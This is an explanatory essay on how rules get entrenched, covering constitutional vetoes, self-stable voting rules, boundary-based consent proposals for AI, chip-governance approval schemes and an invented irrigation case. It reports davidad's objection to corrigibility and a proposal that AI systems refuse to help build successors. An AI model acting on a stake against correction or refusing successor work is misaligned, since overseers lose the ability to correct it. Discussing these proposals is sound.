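People who cannot change a rule often look for a way around it. Levinson and Sachs describe several American examples. The Constitution gives the choice of president to the Electoral College, but states could make the national popular vote decisive by instructing their electors to support its winner. Congress may have lacked the power to set a national drinking age, so it withheld highway money from states that let people under 21 drink. Presidential power and the federal bureaucracy have also grown greatly without formal amendments, largely because judges and politicians came to read the Constitution differently.

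A workaround moves the decision to people who may have different interests from those who held the veto. If judges can reinterpret a clause, for instance, the states that could have blocked an amendment can no longer block the change. When another institution can produce the same result, a high threshold protects incumbents less than it seems to.

Politicians can also protect a law without a special voting threshold. Congress could repeal Social Security by an ordinary vote, but the programme created millions of recipients who defend it. In 2011 Wisconsin's Republican legislature restricted public-sector unions, which had helped fund and organise Democratic campaigns. Levinson and Sachs warn that banning formal entrenchment may encourage such methods, sometimes producing worse policy. For example, politicians who want a climate law to last might choose tradeable pollution permits over a more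 efficient carbon tax, because permits would create interest groups with a reason to defend the law.

### Which vetoes survive

Another response to a blocked change is to abolish the veto. Ganghof and Eppner studied 21 democracies between 1955 and 2015 and found eight with an institution, other than a president or a court, that could stop most ordinary laws. Seven were upper houses, and the eighth was the Finnish minority veto. They scored how much each one restricted governments in ways other than its formal power to block laws. For example, an upper house scored higher if it could dismiss the government or if nobody could dissolve it.

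The third column shows how often control of the main chamber and the veto institution coincided. It gives the share of possible coalitions that had a majority in both bodies or in neither. For Finland, controlling the veto institution meant holding two thirds of the seats.

| Country | Restrictiveness score | Coalitions with the same status in both | What happened by 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 2 | 76 percent | Veto survived |
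| Germany | 2 | 71 percent | Veto survived |
| Italy | 4 | 96 percent | Veto survived |
| Netherlands | 4 | 93 percent | Veto survived |
| Japan | 4 | 90 percent | Veto survived |
| Sweden | 4 | 91 percent | Upper house abolished |
| Finland | 4 | 75 percent | Minority veto abolished |
| Belgium | 4 | 97 percent | Upper house lost its absolute veto |

The two less restrictive vetoes, in Australia and Germany, survived even though different parties often controlled the two chambers. Australian governments can look for different allies in the Senate on each issue. In Germany, each state's members must vote as a bloc, which makes it hard for national parties to control the upper house. The more restrictive vetoes survived only where the same parties usually controlled both chambers, so the veto seldom constrained the government.

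Belgium does not fit this explanation, because its two chambers almost always agreed, yet it weakened its upper house while becoming a federation. The Swedish figure also does not show the Social Democrats' advantage in the upper house, which is why their opponents wanted to abolish that chamber. With only eight cases, other explanations are hard to rule out. Australia and Germany, for example, are both federations whose constitutions are difficult to amend. In Italy, the two chambers had begun to diverge when the government proposed weakening the Senate, but voters rejected the plan in December 2016.

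Ganghof and Eppner conclude that a powerful and restrictive veto may defeat its own purpose unless the constitution is extremely hard to change. If they are right, incumbents who want lasting protection may be better off with a veto that governments will tolerate.

### Voting on the voting rule

A group can also use its voting rule to replace that rule. In *Choosing How to Choose* (2004), Barberà and Jackson study which rules are "self-stable", meaning that they would survive such a vote. Each voter in their model has some probability of favouring a future change and prefers the threshold most likely to produce the outcome she wants.

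In Rae's example of five voters who are each equally likely to favour or oppose a change, each voter loses least often when three votes are required. If the group required four or five votes, all five voters would vote to lower the threshold to three. Simple majority is the only self-stable rule in this case.

The answer changes if some members are more cautious than others. Suppose three of the five expect to support 30 percent of proposals, the other two expect to support 70 percent, and all of them vote independently. Each cautious member gets the outcome they voted for about 71 percent of the time if three votes are required and 76 percent if four are. The three cautious members have enough votes to raise the threshold to four. For each of the other two, this reduces the figure from 62 percent to 41 percent, but lowering the threshold again would take four votes.

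A separate rule for changing the threshold can prevent this. If ordinary decisions need three votes but a new threshold needs four, the cautious members are one vote short of changing it. Barberà and Jackson prove that every group has at least one self-stable pair of rules like this, even if no single rule is self-stable. The common combination of a simple majority for laws and two thirds for amendments can still be unstable if enough voters would prefer a different threshold for laws.

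California's two-thirds requirement for passing school bonds was especially easy to change because a ballot proposition could do it by simple majority. In 2000, Proposition 39 passed with 53.4 percent of the vote and lowered the threshold to 55 percent.

Barberà and Jackson consider only rules that count every vote equally. Gafni's *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) drops this restriction. The paper is partly about online organisations that run on blockchain software, whose members can vote to change how the software counts their votes. Gafni proves that only dictatorship survives in the case where every voter is equally likely to favour or oppose each proposal.

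Rae's five voters show how this can happen. Under simple majority, each gets her way 11/16 of the time. Three of them can raise their share to 12/16 by voting to exclude the other two and deciding everything among themselves. Two of those three can then exclude the third and require both their votes for any change. Each still gets her way 12/16 of the time, so they are indifferent between the two rules, and Gafni's stricter test allows indifferent voters to support a change. They are also indifferent between requiring both votes and letting either of them pass a change alone. Once they adopt the latter rule, either one can make herself dictator, and a dictator has no reason to vote for any other rule.

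If indifferent voters always keep the existing rule, the process stops with the majority of three. To go further, two of them would each have to get their way more than 12/16 of the time, which is impossible for two people who disagree on half of all proposals. Members who look ahead might also refuse the first step, because each could be the next to lose her vote.

Gafni is less confident than Barberà and Jackson that a separate amendment rule offers much protection. Whoever wins ordinary votes may control budgets, appointments and emergency powers, and can use them to make the amendment rule meaningless.

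## How AI proposals make change depend on consent

Researchers have proposed consent rules for what AI systems may do to people, for changing the limits built into AI chips, and for deciding which AI behaviour a society accepts. These rules exist only as proposals and mathematical models.

### Boundaries around people and groups

*«Boundaries», Part 1* (Critch, 2022) defines a boundary as a layer that physically or cognitively separates a living system from its environment. Examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a computer firewall and a national border. Boundaries in this sense are more objective than social norms, though norms often govern how others may cross them. For instance, a man who wants to hug his boss is expected to ask permission first.

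Critch thinks bargaining theory needs boundaries. The theory starts from what each side gets if the talks fail, and usually treats that default as fixed. Suppose Ann and Ben can earn $100 together, but working alone, Ann would earn $30 in her workshop and Ben would earn $10. If they split the $60 gain from cooperating equally, Ann gets $60 in total and Ben gets $40. But if Ben can threaten to wreck the workshop, Ann's default falls to zero, and the same method gives her $45 and Ben $55. A boundary that protects the workshop keeps her default at $30, because she can refuse the deal and still work there alone.

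Critch (2022) applies the idea to AI in *«Boundaries», Part 3b*, treating boundaries as more fundamental than preferences because outsiders can often detect a boundary by measuring how much information crosses it, but can only infer preferences from behaviour. He compares a well-behaved AI system to an electrician, who may affect a customer's home only through repairs the customer has agreed to. An electrician who rigged the thermostat to send emails from the customer's account would cross a boundary, even though the work was electrical.

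The same reasoning applies to changes in the AI system itself. Critch describes a corrigible system (one that accepts correction) as opening its own boundary so that people can shut it down or rewrite it. It must also leave them free to decide whether to do so. The system therefore cannot veto being shut down or rewritten, even though people can veto what it does to them.

David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, made boundaries part of a safety proposal called the Open Agency Architecture. Under this proposal, people would keep a very capable AI system isolated and use its plans only if they could verify them as safe. According to *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, a collection of posts, one test would be whether a plan violates the natural boundaries of humans.

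In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (Lakin and davidad, 2024), davidad agrees that he mainly means boundaries around humans, but also to some degree those around animals and plants, and maybe nations and institutions. He wanted to express mathematically the rules against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding them from cooperation. He did not think boundaries would be enough for safety, since people also need things like clean air and water.

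### The surgeon and other hard cases

Davidad's main example is a patient who consents to surgery to remove a tumour. A system that only protected the boundary of the skin would stop the scalpel even if the patient had consented. To allow the operation, the system needs a way for the patient to permit the crossing, which davidad, following Critch, calls a boundary protocol. In 2024, davidad thought boundary protocols would be strictly better than boundaries alone, but he did not see how to work out their mathematics.

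Without a protocol, the proposal is a ban rather than a consent rule, because no amount of agreement can lift it. The compilation quotes an explanation of davidad's plan that accepts a similar limit: an AI system under such a ban could protect people from violence and pandemics, but probably not from cancer, which grows inside the boundary.

Deciding what counts as a crossing is also difficult. In a comment on Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* (2024), davidad explains that his boundaries divide up a simplified model of cause and effect, not physical space. In the model, for example, other people's words reach a person through the senses. An action pierces the boundary if it makes the model's predictions less accurate than they would otherwise be. Another commenter asked about a series of cases, and davidad gave these answers.

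| Action | Does it pierce the boundary? |
|---|---|
| Distracting someone by speaking | Probably not |
| Destroying all of someone's food sources | Almost surely not |
| Withholding a cure from a dying person | Definitely not |
| Sealing someone's house in concrete while they are inside | Probably |
| Offering someone a bad trade that an advertisement has just primed them to accept | Definitely not |
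| Showing them that advertisement | Maybe |

The concrete pierces the boundary because the model assumes that people can walk out to nearby streets. Destroying someone's food does not pierce it, so davidad wanted to add separate goals such as providing food and water.

Davidad calls the advertising case a weak point of the concept. It is a particular problem for a consent rule, because a sufficiently persuasive AI system could get people to agree to almost anything. One of his suggestions is to forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all. But such a system could not ask for permission, so someone else would have to ask on its behalf.

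### Whose consent counts

In the surgeon example, only the patient has to consent, but when a boundary surrounds a group, no one can tell whether the group has consented without a voting rule that sets whose votes count and how many are needed. Critch counts it as a violation to move money from one company to another without the permission of the "relevant stakeholders", which could mean the directors, a majority of shareholders or every creditor. If nine partners own a firm and five of them agree to a deal, the firm has consented under simple majority but not under a six-vote rule.

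Sometimes the dispute is about where the boundary is. If two countries claim the same valley, both can insist that a road through it needs their consent, and a rule requiring the AI system to ask the owner does not help, because they disagree about who the owner is. Critch observes that wars are mostly about violating boundaries and deciding new ones, but he does not offer a way to settle such claims.

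A commenter on Lakin and davidad's dialogue points out that people have to choose some boundaries, such as those of property and municipalities, and that laws and customs draw them very differently. The commenter suggests building AI systems to match the boundaries the law already protects. This would give the system definite answers in many cases, but those answers would follow current law. The commenter also asks when a fetus or baby gets its own boundary, and whether euthanasia always violates one.

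Some critics doubt that any definition of a boundary can be both useful and safe. One commenter on Lakin's post argues that a narrow boundary leaves easy ways to torture or destroy a person without crossing it. A boundary wide enough to prevent this would overlap with other people's, so everyone would constantly cross everyone else's. The commenter thinks the theory would then be one of implied consent, and the idea of boundaries would add nothing to it.

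Consent may not always be necessary either. In a discussion below the compilation, a critic argues that killing Hitler in 1940 would have been right even though it would have violated his boundary. The compilation's author wonders whether a system should therefore minimise the total number of violations, but dislikes how close this comes to utilitarianism. Minimising the total would also weaken the veto, since a person's refusal would no longer block an action that prevented enough other violations.

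### What Critch and davidad have said since

Davidad has moved away from the plan that made boundaries a safety test. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism* (January 2026), Vals and davidad discussed which values independent minds would come to share. Davidad expected such minds to agree on non-coercion, but not on "one human, one vote", because it is hard to say in general what counts as an individual. He called the idea of non-overlapping individuals an important approximation, but said that all the value and meaning comes from the overlap. If he is right, an AI system that asks for consent person by person also relies on an approximation.

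He left ARIA, a British public research agency, in April 2026, after running its programme on safeguarded AI. According to *Alignment with Awakening*, The Cognitive Revolution's notes to a podcast interview with him later that year, he still supports the engineering work. But the Open Agency Architecture assumed that countries would coordinate to make everyone use AI safely, and he no longer expects that, partly because China is working to make its own advanced chips. He now hopes that many AI systems with good values will form a coalition to defend against systems that lack them.

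Davidad also objects to corrigibility because it trains AI systems to believe that they have no say in what happens to them. His objection conflicts with Critch's 2022 account and adds AI systems to those whose consent might count.

Critch's *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* approaches morality through coordination games, in which players try to give the same answer to a moral question by working out which answer a very diverse population of intelligent beings would converge on. In principle, the question could be whether an action needs someone's consent. But even if diverse beings agree that crossing a border needs permission, they may disagree about where the border is.

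### Chip rules that every approver must sign

A consent rule for hardware can specify in advance who the veto players are. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a report commissioned by ARIA, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss AI chips with an extra processor that could enforce internationally agreed rules on the chips' use. In an appendix, they consider how governments could update those rules.

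In the basic version, every member of a fixed set of approvers must sign each update. The approvers would probably be major states or groups of states, and manufacturers would store the approvers' cryptographic keys in the processor during assembly. Each update would expire after a set time, such as three months. If the approvers could not agree on a new update, some fraction of them, such as a majority, could extend the current one. With five approvers and a majority rule for extensions, all five would have to sign a new update, any three could extend the current one, and it would expire if fewer than three agreed to extend it.

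| What the approvers sign | What happens to the chips |
|---|---|
| All five sign a new ruleset | They switch to the new rules |
| At least three sign an extension, but not all five sign a new ruleset | They keep the current rules |
| Neither of these | They lock down or fall back to a restrictive baseline |

One approver can therefore block a change, but three are needed to block an extension. Although the current rules are the status quo, they are not the default, because they lapse unless three approvers act to keep them.

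### Why unanimity, and what it costs

Aarne and Petrie favour unanimity because it makes the rules hard to abuse. If every approver must sign, a new rule has to reflect real international agreement about a risk, and one group cannot use the rules to advance its own political aims. Adding more approvers, with more varied interests, strengthens this protection but slows agreement, which could be a serious problem when AI is developing quickly.

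Unanimity also lets the most risk-tolerant approver decide how strict the rules can be. Suppose the five approvers would accept a ban on some kind of AI training if the training's yearly risk of disaster were above 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 percent respectively. If they all estimate the risk at 6 percent, four accept the ban and the fifth blocks it. A sixth approver with a limit of 4 percent would make no difference, but one with a limit of 15 percent would make a ban even harder to pass. As Aarne and Petrie note, a larger set of approvers will generally tolerate more risk.

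Once the ban is in force, the most cautious approver can likewise block its removal. The original five would all agree to lift it only if the risk fell below 1 percent. Between 1 and 10 percent, the chips stay under whichever rule already applies, as long as three approvers keep extending it.

The main alternative is a vote, in which an update passes if it gets at least k of n votes. States could have different numbers of votes, and large companies might negotiate some too. Aarne and Petrie worry that a winning coalition could use such a vote against a single state. For example, the coalition might slow down a type of chip that mainly one state uses, to force that state to share its technology.

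They therefore expect every major state to demand enough votes to block an update alone. They put that number at n − k, where an update needs k of n votes, but it is n − k + 1. If an update needs 67 of 100 votes, a state needs 34 to block it. At most two states can hold that many, so the threshold has to rise if three or more insist on a veto.

Aarne and Petrie also see a case for letting a supermajority overrule one state, since this could prevent a dangerous concentration of power. States might accept such a rule if they were unsure which of them it would be used against. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting smaller countries act together as one approver, to give them a stake in the system. That group would need its own rule for deciding when to sign.

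### Extensions, baselines and rules that only loosen

Choosing how many approvers must sign an extension involves a similar trade-off. If one signature were enough, an approver could agree to stricter rules and still extend the old ones for some of its own data centres. If nearly all had to sign, a small group could threaten to shut down everyone's chips unless it got what it wanted. With only three approvers, even a majority requirement lets two of them make demands of the third.

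Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome this leverage, because approvers could use it to demand more safety or a fairer share of the benefits. A more radical version would have no majority extension, so AI development could continue only while every major party consented. They think this would be more feasible if it applied only to chips for research and development. Chips that run finished AI systems could stay in use under a baseline ruleset that prevents research.

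A baseline ruleset is more restrictive than the normal rules and takes effect when they expire. It would always allow computation on a small enough scale, so Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. If it allowed most uses other than research and development, the expiry of the normal rules would do less damage, and the system might not need extensions. States might also be more willing to accept being outvoted, although the major ones would probably still refuse an arrangement that could shut them out of advanced AI research indefinitely. A baseline would be very hard to build into early versions of the chips.

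Another way to prevent abuse is a ratchet, which lets the rules become more permissive but never stricter. The simplest way to make one is to let chip owners decide whether to install updates, since they would install only those that gave them more options. Owners would not have to fear abusive new rules, but nobody could force them to fix a security flaw.

A ratchet is often a poor choice, because it prevents governments from starting with loose rules and tightening them if new evidence confirms a danger. Aarne and Petrie think it could work after a major accident that convinced everyone of the risk but left its extent unclear. The first rules could ban all computation above a moderate scale, and later updates could exempt uses that turned out to be safe. But better algorithms might eventually make computation below the limit dangerous, and a ratchet would prevent governments from lowering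 the limit.

### Combining the consent of many people

When there are only a few approvers, each can have a veto, but almost nothing would pass if everyone in a society had one. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) look for rules that give minorities some power to block proposals without giving everyone a veto. ARIA funded this work too.

Each voter in the model ranks a set of options, such as possible answers from a chatbot or policies for a self-driving car, and marks which ones she approves of. The rule then determines which options have society's consent, which could be all, some or none of them. The model gives no special status to an option already in force.

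The simplest rule is an approval threshold, under which an option passes if at least a given share of voters approve it. Dong and colleagues prove that this is the only kind of rule under which each option is decided separately, all voters count equally, options that every voter considers equally good get the same result, and additional approval never causes an option to be rejected.

An approval threshold doesn't measure how strongly people object. If 70 of 100 voters approve an option, it passes a majority threshold whether the other 30 mildly dislike it or consider it the worst of all. The Disapproval Veto Core, which adapts an idea from the economist Hervé Moulin, gives those 30 some protection. A group of s voters out of n can block an option if none of them approves it and there are enough other options that they all prefer. Those options must make up more than 1 − s/n of the total.

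For 10 voters out of 100, this share is 90 percent. If there are 100 options, all ten voters must prefer at least 91 of them to the one they want to block. If they rank the options in the same order and approve none of them, they can block the nine they like least. A group of 30 must prefer at least 71 options, so under the same conditions it can block the 29 it likes least. Dong and colleagues define a group's veto power as the largest share of options it can block however everyone else votes. Here it is s/n, the group's share of the voters.

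The weakness of this rule is that an option can pass even if nobody approves of it. If all 100 voters dislike an option but disagree about which others are better, there may be no group whose members share enough preferred options to block it.

### The Approval-Weighted Veto Core

One solution would be to double every group's blocking power. No option could then pass without the approval of at least half the voters, but ten voters out of 100 could block about a fifth of all options. The Approval-Weighted Veto Core instead compares the group's size with the number of voters who approve the option. If *a* voters approve an option, a group of *s* non-approving voters can block it when the options they all prefer to it make up more than 1 − *s*/*a* of the total.

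Blocking an option is hardest for a group of s voters when everyone outside the group approves the option. The number of approvers, a, is then n − s, where n is the total number of voters, so the group's veto power is s/(n − s). A group of 10 out of 100 voters has a veto power of 10/90, or 11.1 percent, and a group of 30 has 30/70, or 42.9 percent. With 100 options, the group of 10 can block its 11 worst options, and the group of 30 can block its 42 worst.

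| Size of group, out of 100 | Disapproval Veto Core | Approval-Weighted Veto Core | Doubled blocking power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 percent | 11.1 percent | 20 percent |
| 30 | 30 percent | 42.9 percent | 60 percent |
| 45 | 45 percent | 81.8 percent | 90 percent |

Small groups thus have only slightly more power than their share of the voters, while groups close to half can block most options. The power of the same 30 voters also depends on how many voters approve the option. If only 40 do, the ratio is 30/40, so the group can block the option if they rank it in roughly the bottom three quarters of their options. If fewer than half the voters approve an option, the ratio for those who do not approve it is above 1, so together they can always block it.

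Weighting by approval also prevents an option from becoming harder to block when people who disapprove of every option join the vote. Under the Disapproval Veto Core, suppose 30 of 100 voters all prefer 71 of the 100 options to option X, just enough to block it. Then five people join who disapprove of every option but dislike X least. The 30 are now only 28.6 percent of the voters and would have to prefer more than 71.4 percent of the options to X, so they can no longer block it. This cannot happen under the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, because new opponents don't change the number of people who approve.

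Dong and colleagues add a test for cases where a clearly better option exists. If at least one option has every voter's approval, the test removes all options that anyone disapproves of. Otherwise, it compares options in pairs and keeps those that reach every other option through a chain of wins or ties.

### Five sets of data

Dong and colleagues tested how often the rules go wrong on five datasets. One contains 319 cases in which people ranked four AI answers to an ethical question and could mark answers as unacceptable. The others are 600 artificial elections, nine surveys about real political elections, 60 cases about who should receive a kidney, and 60 about how self-driving cars should behave. The table counts the cases in which a rule let through at least one option that it arguably should have blocked.

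| Data | Cases | Disapproval Veto Core passed an option that under half the voters approved | Majority threshold passed an option that a group could block under the Disapproval Veto Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers | 319 | 52 | 50 |
| Artificial elections | 600 | Some | 115 |
| Political surveys | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Kidney recipients | 60 | 60 | 37 |
| Self-driving cars | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The Approval-Weighted Veto Core made neither mistake in any of the cases tested. The theorems already guarantee this, so the experiments mainly show how often the simpler rules fail. In the political surveys, the least popular option that the Disapproval Veto Core let through was typically approved by only 4 percent of voters. The Approval-Weighted Veto Core passed roughly as many options as a majority threshold did, so protecting minorities did not make it much more restrictive overall.

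The rule often passed options that some voters disapproved of, even when other options had everyone's approval. At least one answer had unanimous approval in 175 of the 319 AI cases, and in most of those the rule also passed other answers. Adding the test for clearly better options prevents this, but it can leave very few options. In the kidney cases, it often left only about one of the 100 possible recipients.

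In the kidney and self-driving data, the researchers calculated these approvals from people's views on general features, such as the characteristics of a kidney recipient, rather than collecting them directly. They also assume that voters answer honestly, although a voter who approves an option can no longer help block it. A group that wanted as much blocking power as possible would therefore have a reason to disapprove of everything except its favourites.

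Dong and colleagues have not found an equally natural rule for a two-thirds threshold. Tripling every group's blocking power under the Disapproval Veto Core would ensure that no option passed without two-thirds approval, but 10 of 100 voters could then block about 30 percent of all options.

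## Testing an AI consent rule for entrenchment

Suppose an AI system controls the gates of an irrigation network in a river valley. A hundred farms each hold rights to 100 megalitres a year, which together account for all the water, and the system may change those rights only if every farm consents. A town downstream has no rights and pays to pipe in water from elsewhere.

The case is invented, but five questions can show whether such a rule would favour existing holders: who can refuse a change, which changes can still pass, who gains from a refusal, what happens without an agreement, and whether the existing arrangement also needs consent.

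### Who can refuse and who gains

Any farm can refuse a change. The town cannot refuse anything, because it holds no rights, and the system does not need its consent.

If the town wants 5 megalitres from each farm and offers nothing in return, every farm will refuse. If the most reluctant farm would accept $8,000 and the others would take less, an offer of $8,000 to each farm can pass. As in Tsebelis's theory, the most reluctant of the 100 farms alone determines whether an offer can pass.

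The farms as a group do not always gain from refusal. Suppose the river's yearly supply falls from 10,000 megalitres to 8,000, and the system fills the oldest rights first. The 80 oldest farms still get 100 megalitres each, while the 20 newest get nothing. The newest farms also hold rights, but they now lose under the unchanged rule. If the rights were equal shares of whatever the river supplies, each farm would get 80 megalitres.

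If the farms cannot agree on a change, the oldest-first rule stays in force, so the oldest farms have no need to compromise. They would reject a plan that gave them 85 megalitres each and the newest farms 60, although it would use exactly the 8,000 megalitres available. If failing to agree instead left every farm with 50 megalitres and the rest in the river, all 100 farms would prefer the plan, so it could pass even though each farm still had a veto.

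### Whether the existing shares must win consent

Suppose a change needs the consent of 90 farms instead of all 100. The 80 oldest farms want the oldest-first rule, and the 20 newest want equal shares. If the oldest-first rule is in force, equal sharing gets 20 votes and fails. If equal sharing is in force, the oldest-first rule gets 80 votes and also fails. Whichever rule is already in force stays in force, as on the nine-member council.

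If both rules had to pass the same test, neither would, because neither has 90 supporters. Testing only changes favours incumbents, and testing the existing arrangement in the same way removes that advantage.

The rules that Dong and colleagues propose test every option alike, but someone still has to choose among the options that pass, and sometimes none pass. A system that runs a river has to set the gates every day, so it would need a fallback. If the fallback is 50 megalitres for each farm, the newest farms have a reason to refuse the oldest-first rule, which gives them nothing. The advantage that incumbents lose may therefore pass to whoever prefers the fallback.

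Testing the existing shares also does little for people without a vote. In a wet year, 95 of the 100 farms might approve of those shares, and the shares would pass a 90 percent test even though nobody had asked the town. If 1,900 town households could vote on the same terms, the shares would need 1,800 of 2,000 votes, and the farms could supply only 100.

Testing the shares every year would also discourage long-term investments such as orchards, so the system might test them only every ten or twenty years.

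### The odds that everyone agrees

Suppose the system proposes to move a canal, and each farm agrees with probability 0.99, whatever the others do. The chance that all 100 farms agree is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. With 1,000 farms, it is about one in 23,000. For an even chance that all 1,000 agree, each would have to agree with a probability of about 0.9993.

A 90 percent threshold gives very different results.

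| Chance that each farm agrees | All of 100 agree | At least 90 of 100 agree | All of 1,000 agree | At least 900 of 1,000 agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 percent | 37 percent | Almost certain | 0.004 percent | Almost certain |
| 95 percent | 0.6 percent | 99 percent | Almost zero | Almost certain |
| 90 percent | 0.003 percent | 58 percent | Almost zero | 53 percent |
| 85 percent | Almost zero | 10 percent | Almost zero | Almost zero |

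Adding farms always makes unanimity less likely. Under the 90 percent rule, it makes the result more predictable, because the share of farms that agree tends to be closer to its average in a larger group. As the group grows, a change with average support of 95 percent becomes more likely to pass, while one with 85 percent becomes almost certain to fail.

These figures assume that each farm decides independently. If the farms instead belong to ten districts of ten that each vote as a bloc, and each bloc agrees with probability 0.99, the chance of unanimity rises from 37 to 90 percent, because there are only ten separate chances of a refusal. The chance of passing a 90 percent threshold falls slightly, to 99.6 percent, since two refusing blocs are enough to stop the change. For a less popular change, bloc voting makes passage more likely under both rules. If each bloc agrees with probability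 0.85, the chance of reaching 90 percent rises from 10 to 54 percent.

An absorbed veto player does not make change harder in Tsebelis's theory, but each independent farm adds a separate chance of refusal. Real veto holders probably fall between these two cases.

Some refusals may also come from holdouts. Under the 90 percent rule, it takes 11 farms to block the change, so a single farm gains no bargaining power by refusing and has little reason to bluff. The lower threshold therefore makes each farm more likely to agree, in addition to allowing more refusals.

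### Why automation might entrench more

Strict enforcement could prevent the workarounds people use in politics. In the valley, a human gatekeeper might let the town take some water during a drought and answer for it later, but an AI system that follows its rule strictly would keep the gate shut.

The philosopher William MacAskill makes a much larger version of this argument in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* (2025). He expects that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, could enforce a constitution indefinitely. People would train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, give it the power to do so, and store copies in several places so that they could later reload the original and check whether its successors had drifted from their goals. MacAskill compares this to calling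 up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to rule on what the US Constitution means. *AGI and Lock-in*, a 2022 report, had argued that AGI would make extremely stable institutions possible.

MacAskill also thinks the first allocation of property could last. If people settle other star systems that are easy to defend, the first owners could in principle keep them forever. Trade might move some to new owners, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first. A reader of the article objected that several such institutions with conflicting values might fight or evolve instead of settling down. That objection is fair for a permanent world order but less relevant to one river where one system controls the gates.

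*Agentic AI* (2026) describes a smaller example from ordinary software. Google redesigned the interface for extensions to its Chrome browser, which volunteers' lists of content to filter had relied on. The lists survived, but Chrome could no longer run them in full. Before the redesign, users who disliked a filtering decision could propose a change, argue about it in a forum or make their own version of the list. We can learn little about consent rules from this case because one company decided on the redesign, but it shows how a technical design can remove the means of contesting an arrangement.

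Strict long-term enforcement would also have to continue after the AI system is replaced. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which discusses how the United States could guarantee that its AI will respect other states' sovereignty, suggests that each system could refuse to help build a successor without the same guarantee. But the paper says that steering AI behaviour is already difficult and would presumably be harder across many generations. The method would also suppress people's ability to change a system's goals, which many researchers consider necessary for preventing accidents, and it could lock in a badly chosen principle as well as state sovereignty.

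Automation might also increase the number of vetoes. A parliament asks only a few parties to agree, partly because asking everyone would take too long. An AI system could ask thousands of holders in a minute, so its designers might give each of them a veto. As the calculation for 1,000 farms shows, this could stop nearly every change even if almost everyone wanted it.

The town and anyone who might want to farm in the valley later would have no say. Political systems exclude such people too, as the Texas protest rule did with tenants and future residents. But the townspeople can vote for a legislature that could change the water law. If the AI system needs the holders' consent to open the gates, the gates may stay closed even after the law changes.

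### Why it might entrench less

The case for less entrenchment begins with the cost of bargaining. The economist Ronald Coase argued that people could settle conflicts over problems such as pollution through private deals if bargaining were cheap and easy. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a 2025 chapter from the National Bureau of Economic Research, expects AI agents to dramatically reduce the costs of searching, negotiating and transacting. Obadia (2026) makes a similar argument in a research programme for ARIA, and hopes AI agents will faithfully represent people in negotiations.

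Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, applies the idea to neighbourhoods in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025). In Krier's example, a developer's agent looks for the price at which every homeowner would agree to a new building. If the developer will pay that price, the project goes ahead and the homeowners receive compensation; otherwise, the neighbourhood stays as it is.

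Krier suggests a voluntary bargaining club to deal with holdouts. Each owner privately enters the lowest price she would accept, and software combines the figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. He argues that owners would not benefit from exaggerating their minimum, because doing so might prevent a deal and everyone receives the same price anyway.

This does not work if every owner must agree, because the highest demand then sets the price, and whoever makes it has a reason to inflate it. Suppose the town would pay up to $1 million in total for 5 megalitres from each of the 100 farms. Ninety-nine owners would accept $5,000 each, and the last would accept $8,000. The lowest common price they would all accept is $8,000, for a total of $800,000. If the last owner claims to need $10,000, the total rises to $1 million, the town still pays, and that owner has gained $2,000 by exaggerating.

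If the town needs water from only 90 of the 100 farms, owners no longer gain by exaggerating how much they need to be paid. The system can buy from the 90 that ask for the least and pay each of them what the 91st asked, so no seller sets her own price. Farms can sell water separately, but a canal that has to cross all 100 farms still needs every owner's consent.

Krier also suggests that owners who keep naming extreme prices lose voting weight or pay a fee, much like a tax on the value they claim. Under such a tax, an owner who says her property is worth $10 million in order to block a project would pay tax on $10 million. This would discourage bluffing, but an owner who really is that attached to her home would pay the same tax as a bluffer.

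The other remedy is to make any group that vetoes a change reimburse the people who lose from the veto. If refusing the town's offer costs the town's residents $300,000, the farms that refuse would owe them $300,000. The farms would then have to take outsiders' losses into account, and incumbents would lose much of their advantage. The farms would probably never consent to this later, so the system's designers would have to include it from the start.

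Easy bargaining could also help people block changes. Krier imagines the agents of 10,000 residents forming a coalition in a nanosecond to demand payment from a polluting factory. Eleven farms could form one just as quickly to keep a proposal below a 90 percent threshold, which would give a single refusal some value.

Even when bargaining works perfectly and the town gets the water, the farms keep the advantage of having held the rights first, because the town must pay them up to $1 million for water they received free. People who are too poor to make an offer, or not yet born, get neither the water nor the money. Krier suggests a separate democratic procedure with equal votes for some community decisions, which would help poorer residents but not future ones.

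Scheduled expiry depends less on anyone's willingness to sell. An AI system could end the farms' rights on a fixed date unless the farms won consent again. Aarne and Petrie describe chip rules that lapse in the same way unless enough approvers extend them. Here strict enforcement works against incumbents, who cannot quietly persuade an official to overlook the date.

The two sets of arguments therefore apply to different situations. Automation seems likely to make an arrangement easier to change if its holders would give it up for a price somebody can pay, or if it ends by default. It could well make an arrangement harder to change if its holders refuse to sell, especially if the people who would benefit from a change have no vote or money.

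### What happens when language models vote

Researchers have begun to test how groups of language models decide. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, had three agents discuss questions from six standard tests. All three ran on Llama 3 8B, but each took the role of a different expert. Under the consensus rules, the agents revised a shared answer until enough of them agreed. Under simple voting, they discussed the question for three rounds and then chose among several answers.

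| Test | Majority consensus | Supermajority consensus | Unanimous consensus | Simple vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 53.2 | 54.6 | 54.2 | 53.3 |
| Harder specialist knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 36.4 | 35.2 | 36.3 | 32.0 |
| Questions that are hard to look up (GPQA) | 32.3 | 30.7 | 30.0 | 30.5 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) | 43.1 | 44.4 | 43.4 | 56.2 |
| Reasoning in several steps (StrategyQA) | 59.9 | 56.4 | 58.8 | 58.5 |
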